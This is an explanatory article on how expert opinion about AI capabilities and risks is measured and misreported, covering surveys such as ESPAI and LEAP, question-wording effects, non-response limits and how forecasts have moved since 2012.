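# Expert consensus on AI capabilities: how it has shifted and how it has been misreported

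## What "experts agree" can mean

Expert consensus is broad agreement among the relevant specialists about a question in their field. In artificial intelligence (AI), the question often concerns a capability claim, a statement about what AI systems can or cannot do, now or in the future. Newspapers, politicians and campaigners regularly tell the public that "AI experts" believe, for instance, that machines will soon do most office work or that they cannot reason at all. Some psychologists think these reports influence the public, because people who perceive agreement among scientists become more willing to accept the belief and to support acting on it.

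One example is *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, an article by Ben Turner on the popular science website Live Science. It reported on a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76 percent of 475 respondents thought that scaling (improving AI models by using more computing power, more data and larger models) was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no fixed definition; Turner used it for systems that learn as well as people do, or better. The headline is true only if the 475 respondents are a fair sample of "scientists", 76 percent is enough for "agree", "dead end" means the same as "unlikely to succeed by scaling", and scientists still hold the view when somebody reads the article.

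Other wording requires much less to be true. The headline of Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), in the defence publication Defense One, continues "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". Two experts are enough to make "experts say" true, and "may" fits any probability above zero, so both headlines could be accurate on the same day.

### Consensus, majority, median and average

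A majority is more than half of the people who answered, but no rule sets the share at which a majority becomes a consensus. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (the part of computer science that deals with human language), 57 percent agreed that recent research had brought significant progress towards AGI. That is a majority but surely not a consensus. Ninety-five percent surely would be a consensus, and the 76 percent behind the Live Science headline is arguable.

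A hundred researchers can share a hunch without having reached a scientific consensus. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, describes a consensus as the set of facts that the relevant scientists have managed to agree on through experiments, argument and seeing whose predictions come true. Reaching that agreement can take decades. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Cotra puts the consensus on global warming about eighty years later.

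AI researchers work under very different conditions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which the AI tools of early 2025 made software developers a little slower. When METR turned to the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down because developers dropped out or changed what they worked on, afraid of having to do their normal tasks without AI. Cotra thinks the field is far from a "bulletproof consensus on anything", but that fast progress could bring agreement with it.

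Reading forecasts requires two more terms, median and mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. The mean, usually called the average, is the sum of the answers divided by their number. Suppose that every expert in three groups of 100 forecasts the year in which an AI system will first run a company without human help.

| Group | Forecasts | Median | Mean | Experts who expect it by 2040 | Experts within two years of 2040 |
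|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 each for 2038, 2039, 2040, 2041 and 2042 | 2040 | 2040 | 60 | 100 |
| B | 45 for 2030, 10 for 2040, 45 for 2050 | 2040 | 2040 | 55 | 10 |
| C | 30 for 2030, 21 for 2040, 49 for 2100 | 2040 | 2066 | 51 | 21 |

A journalist could write "experts expect it in 2040", or even "most experts expect it by 2040", about any of these groups without printing a false number. Only Group A has a consensus. In Group B, ninety of the hundred experts think 2040 is wrong by a decade. In Group C, almost half think it will not happen this century, and their late dates pull the mean 26 years past the median. A government that prepared for 2040 would be sensible if it had consulted Group A, but if it had consulted Group B it would be following the advice of only ten of its hundred experts.

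Real surveys look more like B and C than like A. In 2023, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016, asked researchers how probable it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among 1,321 respondents. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. Campaigners can accurately quote either figure, depending on whether they want a large number or a small one.

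The "average expert" is a further step away from the data. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* is about a panel whose members gave, on average, a 23 percent chance to a scenario of very rapid AI progress by 2030. That average could come from a hundred people who all think 23 percent, or from 25 who think 80 percent and 75 who think 4 percent, in which case no expert holds the average view. "Disagrees" is also not quite the right word for someone who gives a 23 percent chance to an event of that size, since most people would take precautions against it.

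### Three readings of "AI cannot reason"

Even a unanimous answer is of little use if the respondents understood the question differently. Claims that AI "cannot" do something are especially open to different interpretations. "AI cannot reason", for example, can be read in at least three ways, each needing different evidence.

On the task reading, today's systems fail certain tasks that call for reasoning. Testing settles this if the speaker names the systems, the tasks and the date. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, called the performance of AI systems "jagged". As of February 2026, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, yet still struggled to count objects in an image, to reason about physical space and to recover from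 basic errors in longer pieces of work. Someone could quote either half of that finding as proof. Evidence of failure also goes out of date quickly, because the next model may pass. And a system that gets a task right six times in ten is unreliable at it, which is different from being unable to do it.

On the method reading, the current way of building AI will never produce reasoning, however far developers push it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped organise the AAAI report, gave Live Science a similar argument about human-level intelligence. He said current approaches all involve training large feedforward circuits, networks that pass information in one direction from input to output. He argued that these circuits represent concepts badly because they have to be enormous to capture a concept even approximately, so they need vast amounts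 of data and still end up with gaps. As evidence, he pointed out that ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

Today's failures are only weak evidence for this reading, since a good method at an early stage would be just as likely to produce them. A mathematical proof of a limit would be much stronger evidence, as would a particular failure that persisted while models became a hundred times larger. A single success by a system of the same kind would refute this reading, but people could then dispute what counts as the same kind. Reasoning models, for example, are language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text) that developers have trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. Turner's article presented them as a way forward distinct from plain scaling. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied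 after a model's initial training, though more computing power in the initial training still helps. So if a reasoning model does what a sceptic thought impossible, the sceptic can say that developers changed the method, and the sceptic's opponents can say that they did not. The only way to prevent this dispute is to settle beforehand which changes would count as a new method.

On the definition reading, nothing the systems do counts as *real* reasoning. When O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of researchers for their greatest worry in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, one complained that people do not recognise current AI as "a fancy description of various statistical methods". Another respondent, quoted by Karanam in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, wrote "AI does not think and has no ethics or morals". The evidence that could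 settle this depends on what the speaker means by reasoning. If it means reaching a conclusion by valid steps instead of recalling it, then unfamiliar problems and studies of a model's inner workings are relevant. If it means conscious understanding, test scores can't settle the question. Someone who takes this second view can still expect a machine to prove theorems that no human could prove, because the view is a claim about a word, or perhaps about minds, and does not predict what AI will be able to do.

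Three experts could therefore all agree with the statement "AI cannot reason" without sharing any belief about AI. A speaker can also switch between the readings, presenting a failed test as evidence of a permanent limit, or falling back on the definition when a system passes the test.

"AI lacks agency" can be read in the same three ways. On the task reading, today's systems cannot finish a long piece of work without a person guiding them. Researchers can measure this, but the measurements need dates because the results change. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human up to about half an hour, compared with less than ten minutes a year earlier. On the method reading, systems that learn by predicting text will never pursue goals in the world. Cotra recalls that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents at all,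 or let them run without a human supervising each step, and notes that developers have since done both. The relevant evidence is what these agents do over long periods. On the definition reading, an AI system has no will or intentions of its own. That may be true even of a system that runs for days unsupervised, so it cannot be used to judge how much supervision a system needs.

### Where claims about consensus come from

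Most statements about what AI experts believe go back to one of four kinds of source. One is the author survey, which goes to everyone who published at chosen conferences or journals, or to a large random sample of them. ESPAI is an example. O'Donovan and colleagues ran another in the summer of 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 answers, about one for every 23 people invited. Author surveys cover a broad group because the organisers do not choose people for their opinions, but they are weakened by self-selection among those who reply. O'Donovan and colleagues also object to surveys that ask authors for forecasts, because they say these mask the uncertainty and diversity normal in science. Publishing a paper on machine learning shows knowledge of the subject, but it does not show skill at forecasting.

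An expert panel is a fixed group of specialists who answer questions repeatedly over months or years. The 23 percent that Gizmodo reported came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. When the same people answer each time, a shift in the results means that somebody changed their mind, whereas two author surveys can differ merely because different people replied. The drawback is that the organisers choose the members. LEAP's organisers selected partly on reputation, looking for people whom policymakers and business leaders would be most likely to consult, and they included economists as well as AI researchers.

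A signed statement is written first, and experts then choose whether to sign it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. At least that many people in the industry therefore endorse the request, but nobody knows how many of their colleagues read the text and declined. People who sign the same statement may also hold quite different beliefs. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the statement helps make it common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Shengjia Zhao wrote that the leading companies are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Zhao's opinion cannot be attributed to the other 1,170 signatories.

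Campaigners sometimes claim that "experts agree" on the basis of signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is a web page about a statement against the AI company Anthropic, signed by Nobel laureates, founders of AI companies and the psychologist Steven Pinker, among others. The page opens with the claim that "Experts agree" the race for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can build its own successors, will rapidly create systems beyond human control. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, adds a sentence beginning "Most experts believe". The institute cites no survey for either statement.

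Some evidence supports Aguirre's view. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But a risk can be severe without being certain, and the interviewees disagreed about timing. Those at universities were also more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies, so what experts believed depended partly on where they worked.

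Official syntheses, finally, are evidence reviews that governments or international bodies set up. The main one for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. A panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, as did outside specialists, companies and civil society groups. In all, more than 100 experts took part.

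The contributors warn in a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, or even of Bengio, so the report does not show that "100 experts agree" with everything in it. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions are met, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a "normal technology". In the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Some of the experts whose views they summarised thought the worst risks were decades away, and others thought those risks could come within a few years. A synthesis of this kind is a good guide to the evidence and to where specialists disagree, but it cannot be used to count how many experts hold a given view.

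### Four kinds of misreporting

Misreporting a survey is different from asking poor questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in an ESPAI survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey's extinction scenarios did not make clear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that it is important to know whether most researchers regard the risk as a concern. If van Erven is right, even an accurate report of the results would mislead. The reporting errors described below can also affect well-designed surveys.

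A writer may report the answer to one question as if it answered another. O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and about 3 percent of the answers concerned existential risk, the danger that AI ends or permanently cripples humanity. Karanam, who had worked on the survey, wrote it up under the headline question of whether AI researchers are concerned about that threat, with the answer "Our survey suggests not". But respondents could name only their greatest worry, so the 3 percent does not show how many were concerned about existential risk at all. Only 8.8 percent named misinformation, yet disinformation was among the top three harms when the same respondents could tick as many as they liked from a list. The list did not settle what they think about extinction either.

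A writer may also replace the group that answered with a wider one. The full headline of Improve the News' *Survey* is "Survey: 36% of Researchers Fear ‘Nuclear Level’ AI Catastrophe". The figure matches *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, where 36 percent found it plausible that AI could produce a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. If that is the source, the headline widened natural language processing researchers to "researchers" and changed "plausible" to "fear". The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* is a milder case, since its opening paragraph makes plain that the 350 were foreign policy experts. Their views on whether governments are keeping up with AI are useful, but quoting the headline alone makes them sound like authorities on the technology.

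Reports can also reduce a spread of expert answers to one figure. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the LEAP experts in 2025 put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040 at 81 percent, while another quarter put it at 30 percent. Any single number between the two would be an arithmetically correct summary, but it would leave out the most interesting part of the result, which is that people with access to the same evidence disagreed so widely.

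The last kind is a report that leaves out the survey's date. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers in June and July 2024 and published the paper in March 2026. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), which covered the early results, reported that the answers were from the previous summer, before reasoning models arrived. Karanam gave no date for the survey, so readers of that article can't tell that the respondents had never used a reasoning model.

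## How question wording and the choice of respondents shape a survey's result

Even a news report that accurately gives a survey's results and date still reflects the organisers' choices about whom to invite, how to word the questions and how to combine thousands of answers into one number. ESPAI is useful for seeing the effects of such choices because AI Impacts deliberately varied the wording and published the differences.

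### From 20,000 invitations to one date

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers. Grace writes in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, that these were all the recent authors at five conferences and one journal whose contact details the team could find. AI Impacts paid participants $50 and sent many reminders. 2,778 people answered, about 15 percent of those it contacted.

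*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a survey that gave each respondent a random selection of questions. It asked about 39 specific tasks, for example, but each person saw only four, so each task received around 250 estimates. The survey often randomized the wording of a question as well. The groups that saw different wordings should therefore be similar, and a large gap between their answers can be attributed to the wording.

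AI Impacts asked about dates in two forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, it gave three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and asked how many years it would take for the event to become that likely. In the fixed-years form, it gave three points in time, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked how likely the event was by each. Each respondent answered in one form throughout and gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each event.

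Three pairs leave gaps in between, so Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. It gives the probability that the event happens within *t* years:

F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx ÷ (Γ(k) θ^k)

Here *k* sets the curve's shape, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and the denominator makes the total probability 1. The curve starts at zero today and always approaches 100 percent, so a respondent who doubts that the event will ever happen can only be given a curve that rises very slowly.

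Grace and colleagues then averaged the curves year by year and took the year in which the average reached 50 percent as their forecast. Suppose three people think an event has a 50 percent chance of happening within 10, 20 and 200 years. With the simplest gamma shape (k = 1), each curve is F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where *m* is the number of years that person gave. After 25.5 years the three probabilities are 83, 59 and 8 percent, which average 50. The forecast would be 25.5 years, although the middle respondent said 20 and the mean of the three answers is 77.

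For high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the averaged curve reached 50 percent in 2047. This does not mean that half of experts expect it by 2047, though it is easy to read it that way. In the toy example, two of the three people think the event more likely than not by the published date. The curve's narrow confidence interval can also be misread as a sign that experts agree. Grace and colleagues point out that it is narrower than in the previous round because more people answered, and that respondents' predictions had not converged.

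### Same event, different dates

The two ways of asking about dates gave very different results. People who saw the fixed-probabilities form put the 50 percent point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, in 2040, while those who saw the fixed-years form put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published 2047 combines the two. The 17-year gap between the forms is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so comparing ESPAI with another survey requires knowing which form the other survey used.

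Both forms influence the answers. Giving respondents a list of years suggests which years are worth considering, while giving them a list of probabilities makes them all name a date by which the event is 90 percent likely, even if they can't imagine being that sure. AI Impacts has found the same pattern, with later dates from the fixed-years form, in every round it has reported since 2016.

Changing the event's description had a much larger effect. Some respondents were asked about high-level machine intelligence and others about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The second group's averaged forecast reached a 50 percent probability in 2116, 69 years later than the first group's.

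The dates for machine intelligence and for full automation of occupations are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, or at least depend heavily on them, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, there should be little left in any occupation for a person to do better. Both questions also included instructions to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know its cause, but they name two differences that may matter. Only the question about machine intelligence included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before respondents dated full automation, they had to date the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last to go.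 Imagining the hardest job to automate may well lead someone to choose a later date for all of them.

A separate calculation in the same survey weakly supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years implied by 2047 and far from the 93 implied by 2116. This evidence is weak because each projection covers only one area, and AI can reach human level at recognising images while other areas lag far behind.

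A writer could cite the paper's abstract to say either that researchers expect machines to beat people at every task by 2047 or that they do not expect all jobs to be automatable until 2116.

### Two surveys with opposite headlines

Because they asked different questions, two teams reached conclusions about the danger of human extinction that sound incompatible. *Visions, values, voices* (2025) is the first report on O'Donovan and colleagues' survey at University College London, which aimed to learn researchers' values and their visions for the future of AI. In one open question, the team asked respondents to name their greatest worry.

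Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 3,718 wrote an answer, and O'Donovan and colleagues classed 3.4 percent of those answers (about 126) as existential risk. The 3 percent in Karanam's article is therefore correct, but it is a share of the 3,718, not of the "over 4,000" people the article mentions.

The figure also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. They sorted them by hand into 51 categories and could assign each answer to up to three. Existential risk was separate from four related categories: alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). One respondent's fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems became more capable was counted under disempowerment, although ESPAI counts permanent and severe disempowerment together with extinction. All five categories together come to at most 12 percent, since some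 answers may have fallen into several. O'Donovan and colleagues did combine four categories about the misuse and overuse of AI, which came to nearly 25 percent. Misuse is well ahead either way, but existential risk missed the top ten, as Karanam remarked, partly because of how the answers were sorted.

ESPAI asked every respondent for the probability that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It also asked each respondent one of three randomly assigned questions about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

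| What ESPAI asked about in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least a 10 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, as one of five outcomes that had to add up to 100 percent | 2,704 | 5 percent | 38 percent |
| Extinction or similar, caused by AI | 1,321 | 5 percent | 47 percent |
| Extinction or similar, because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10 percent | 51 percent |
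| Extinction or similar, caused by AI within 100 years | 655 | 5 percent | 41 percent |

In the table, extinction caused by losing control of AI received a higher median than extinction caused by AI in general, even though it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely. Chance could explain part of the difference between 47 and 51 percent, but naming a cause may also make an outcome easier to imagine.

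The 3.4 percent and the 38 to 51 percent do not contradict each other. A researcher who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will one day wipe out humanity, and is certain that it is already flooding social media with lies, would write "misinformation" in the London survey and belong to the 38 percent in ESPAI. The London survey's own list of harms produced a similar jump. Tech Brew reported that 77 percent ticked misinformation and fake news, compared with the 8.8 percent who had named misinformation unprompted.

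The two surveys agreed fairly well where they used similar formats. In ESPAI, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of eleven scenarios. Respondents in both surveys were also mostly hopeful. In ESPAI, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and in the London survey, 54 percent saw more benefits than risks and 33 percent saw them as roughly equal. Nearly half of the ESPAI respondents who leaned towards good outcomes still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad ones.

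Both teams' results can be overinterpreted. O'Donovan and colleagues infer from their open question that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence, but in the same survey 51 percent agreed that AGI, which the survey left undefined, is inevitable. Someone who worries most about misuse may still think AI could become far more powerful. An ESPAI respondent may have typed "10 percent" for an event they had hardly ever thought about, so the number alone does not show that they worry about it.

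### Objections to ESPAI and Grace's replies

Some complaints about ESPAI come from misunderstanding its design. AI Impacts showed most questions to 5 to 50 percent of respondents, so low counts beside individual questions do not mean that most people skipped them. Grace reports that, on average, 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it, and that even the most skipped question got answers from 90 percent.

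Few people left in annoyance when extinction came up, since 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end. Grace also considers a worst case, in which the 5 percent who dropped out were the least worried people. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 47th percentile, which is still 5 percent. This reply seems conclusive, but only for people who had begun the survey.

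The 15 percent response rate is more serious. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26 percent, in which lists of over 20,000 people would be expected to yield about 10 percent. She contrasts ESPAI's 15 percent with 4 percent for the London survey. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 15 percent counts everyone who entered any answer, while the 4 percent counts only completed questionnaires kept for analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6 percent for London, which counts every survey started. ESPAI, which paid its respondents while the London survey did not, is still well ahead on completion, since about 14 percent of its invitees reached the last question and about 5 percent of London's completed the survey.

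Critics also suspect that people who fear AI were more willing to take part. O'Donovan and colleagues describe the survey's organisers as focused on existential risk. Grace agrees that AI safety researchers probably answered more often than others, but gives several reasons to think the effect is small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In 2022 she tried various combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and response rates hardly changed. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which is roughly an upper limit on the share who work on AI safety.

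Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about those effects. Their median probability of extinction or similar was 5 percent, the same as everybody else's, so worried specialists did not create the headline figure. But this check would miss researchers who find the whole subject silly and delete the invitation. An informal poll, which Grace calls tiny, suggested that perhaps 10 percent of non-respondents declined because of their opinions. She doubts the figure is that high, but if it were, the objectors would be 8.5 percent of everyone invited, since 15 percent responded. Of the respondents, 58 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. If every objector would have said zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, that share would fall to 53 percent and the median would remain at 5.

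Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and both have also supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. Grace replies that money for this kind of research is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the survey money went to respondents, and she thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to be obliged to introduce some. This is a fair answer to the charge of slanted results, but not to the milder worry that an organisation interested in extinction will ask about extinction, and that the answers will then make the subject look more prominent among researchers than it is. The London team's open question helps correct for this, even if its answers can't replace ESPAI's.

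O'Donovan and colleagues, who reject forecast questions altogether, also object that ESPAI treats researchers as though they had privileged access to the future. Grace concedes much of this, acknowledging that experts' predictions vary with the wording and differ so widely that most of them must be far wrong. But she argues that even rough guesses are enough to refute the claim people used to make that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. She adds that governments have to act on somebody's guess, and she would rather it came from a large number of well-informed people.

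People who write "5 percent" may not mean it. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that anyone whose real estimate was tiny would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not to 5. She also notes that researchers who have thought most about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. As far as she knows, only one study has found the effect, and nobody has tested it on the ESPAI sample, so it remains the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the 5 percent figure.

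Grace also accepts that the phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" leaves unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and she thinks calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. Van Erven's complaint about vague scenarios is partly the same point.

### How much silence could hide

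The damage that non-response could do has an exact limit. Let *r* be the share of invited people who respond and *p* the share of respondents who agree with some statement. The respondents who agree make up *rp* of everyone invited. The people who stayed silent make up 1 − *r*, and all of them or none of them might agree. The true share among everyone invited therefore lies between

rp and rp + (1 − r).

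Suppose 15 of every 100 people invited to a survey respond, and 9 of those 15, or 60 percent, agree with a statement. If none of the 85 who did not respond agree, the true share is 9 percent, and if all of them do, it is 94 percent. That range is 85 points wide, the same as the share who did not respond, and inviting more people does not narrow it. The usual margin of error for 2,778 respondents would be about 2 points either way, but it covers only random variation in who is sampled, not the difference between people who respond and people who don't.

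No survey with a response rate below one half can prove, by arithmetic alone, that a majority of those invited hold a view. Even if all the respondents agreed, they would be less than half of those invited. About 3.7 percent of those invited answered the London survey's open question, so the share of all those invited who considered existential risk the greatest worry could be anywhere from 0.1 to 96 percent.

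In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reprint the invitation they sent over a decade ago to the hundred most cited people in AI. They warned that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", and urged even those who thought the exercise futile to answer. Few surveys since have come close to that response rate.

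The limits assume complete ignorance about the silent people, which is too pessimistic. If *q* is the share of non-respondents who agree, then

true share = p + (1 − r)(q − p).

The error from non-response depends on how far non-respondents differ from respondents. If the two groups differ by at most 10 points, a survey that finds 60 percent agreement at a 15 percent response rate implies a range from 51.5 to 68.5 percent among everyone invited. The majority would become a minority only if fewer than about 48 percent of non-respondents agreed, 12 points below the respondents. Certain kinds of evidence help to judge whether a gap that large is plausible in a given survey.

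Survey organisers can check for some differences between respondents and non-respondents by looking up people's traits. AI Impacts did this for ESPAI and found that women responded at about 66 percent of the overall rate. Since women were around one in ten of those invited, even a 20-point difference of opinion between women and men would change the overall result by less than a point. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84 percent of the overall rate, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence sooner and gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for that would make ESPAI's results slightly more alarming, though its critics suspect the opposite bias. These comparisons cover only traits that can be found online, so they can't show whether people who think the subject is nonsense were less likely to respond.

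There is more direct evidence about why people declined, but very little of it. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Out of tens of thousands, twelve did so, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. The most informative approach would be to get answers from people who at first refused. Grace suggests paying some of them much more than $50 and measuring whether their opinions differ. Until somebody does this, it is reasonable to treat ESPAI's medians as roughly right for the people it invited, but risky to rely on any result that a gap of about ten points would overturn.

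### Whom the organisers ask

Even if everyone invited to a survey responds, the result reflects only the views of those invited. Grace and colleagues summarise a study in which Karger and colleagues asked several groups in 2022 how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 percent among AI experts, 2 percent among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75 percent among specialists in existential risk generally. Among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, it was 0.38 percent. Any of these figures could be reported as the view of "experts", although the highest is about twelve times the lowest. The groups were small, with 59 subject experts, 15 general specialists in existential risk and 88 superforecasters, so the precise figures matter less than the gap between the superforecasters and the other groups.

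In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked its own staff and US adults largely the same questions. Its report, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), found that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought that by then AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

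A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes how the two polls worked. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults who had signed up to an online panel, and weighted their answers to match the population. It asked half of them about 2030 and the other half about 2027. The 1,334 staff answered an internal poll, which Anthropic did not weight. Members of the public could say "don't know", and 12 to 21 percent did, depending on the question. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". The analysis leaves out the "don't knows", so the 39 percent is a share of those who gave an opinion. As a share of everyone who saw the question, it would be between 31 and 34 percent. Morning Consult repeated the poll in September with 7,613 adults, and the figure rose to 44 percent, the biggest change on any question.

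None of this comes close to explaining the gap of some 50 points. The staff may know more. They use the most advanced systems every day, and 59 percent said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work. But people who already expected rapid progress were probably more likely to join an AI company, AI does much of the work there well, and staff may gain financially if their forecast comes true. Sacher and colleagues found that the two groups reasoned about jobs in much the same way, since in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. This suggests that the groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, but it does not show which group is right.

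The poll covered every department at Anthropic, including people who do no research, and nobody at other companies or universities. It would therefore also be a mistake to quote the 91 percent as the view of "AI researchers".

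## How expert forecasts of AI have moved since 2012

Wording and the choice of respondents can shift a forecast by decades, so only repeated questions can show whether experts have changed their minds. ESPAI has surveyed new samples of researchers with nearly the same questions since 2016, and LEAP has surveyed the same people repeatedly since 2025.

### The surveys of 2012 to 2016

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller sent a questionnaire to about 550 people, 170 of whom answered. Bostrom and Müller asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that "high-level machine intelligence" existed, meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 for the 50 percent chance and 2075 for the 90 percent chance. Respondents expected superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people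 at almost everything, within another 30 years, and they put the chance that this would turn out bad or extremely bad at about one in three.

The 170 respondents came from four groups. The largest, 72 people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), gave a median of 2040. The 29 who answered from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers gave a median of 2050. People who attend AGI conferences usually take the idea seriously already, so the overall figure of 2040 depends a good deal on who was surveyed. Bostrom and Müller's summary, "around 2040–2050", is fairer than either year alone.

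For the first ESPAI, in 2016, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It received 352 responses, and the averaged forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061. Two differences could each explain why this date is later than the earlier forecast of 2040. ESPAI used the same term for a much harder milestone, which required machines to be able to do every task and not just most professions. Its respondents also had not been recruited at meetings about AGI.

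*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that first round, also gives the median answers on full automation of labour: 50 years until a 10 percent chance, 100 years until a 50 percent chance and 200 years until a 90 percent chance. Counted from 2016, the 50 percent point is 2116. Grace and colleagues give 2136 for the same round because they average all the respondents' curves instead of taking the median answer. Their averaged date for the 2023 round happens to be 2116, so comparing the 2016 median with the 2023 average would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed in seven years, when the averaged date had moved 20 years earlier.

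### From 2022 to 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022, again with authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people answered. The forecast date for full automation moved from 2136 to 2164, while the date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060. That small change is surprising because GPT-3, released between the two surveys, had convinced many people outside the field that AI had changed.

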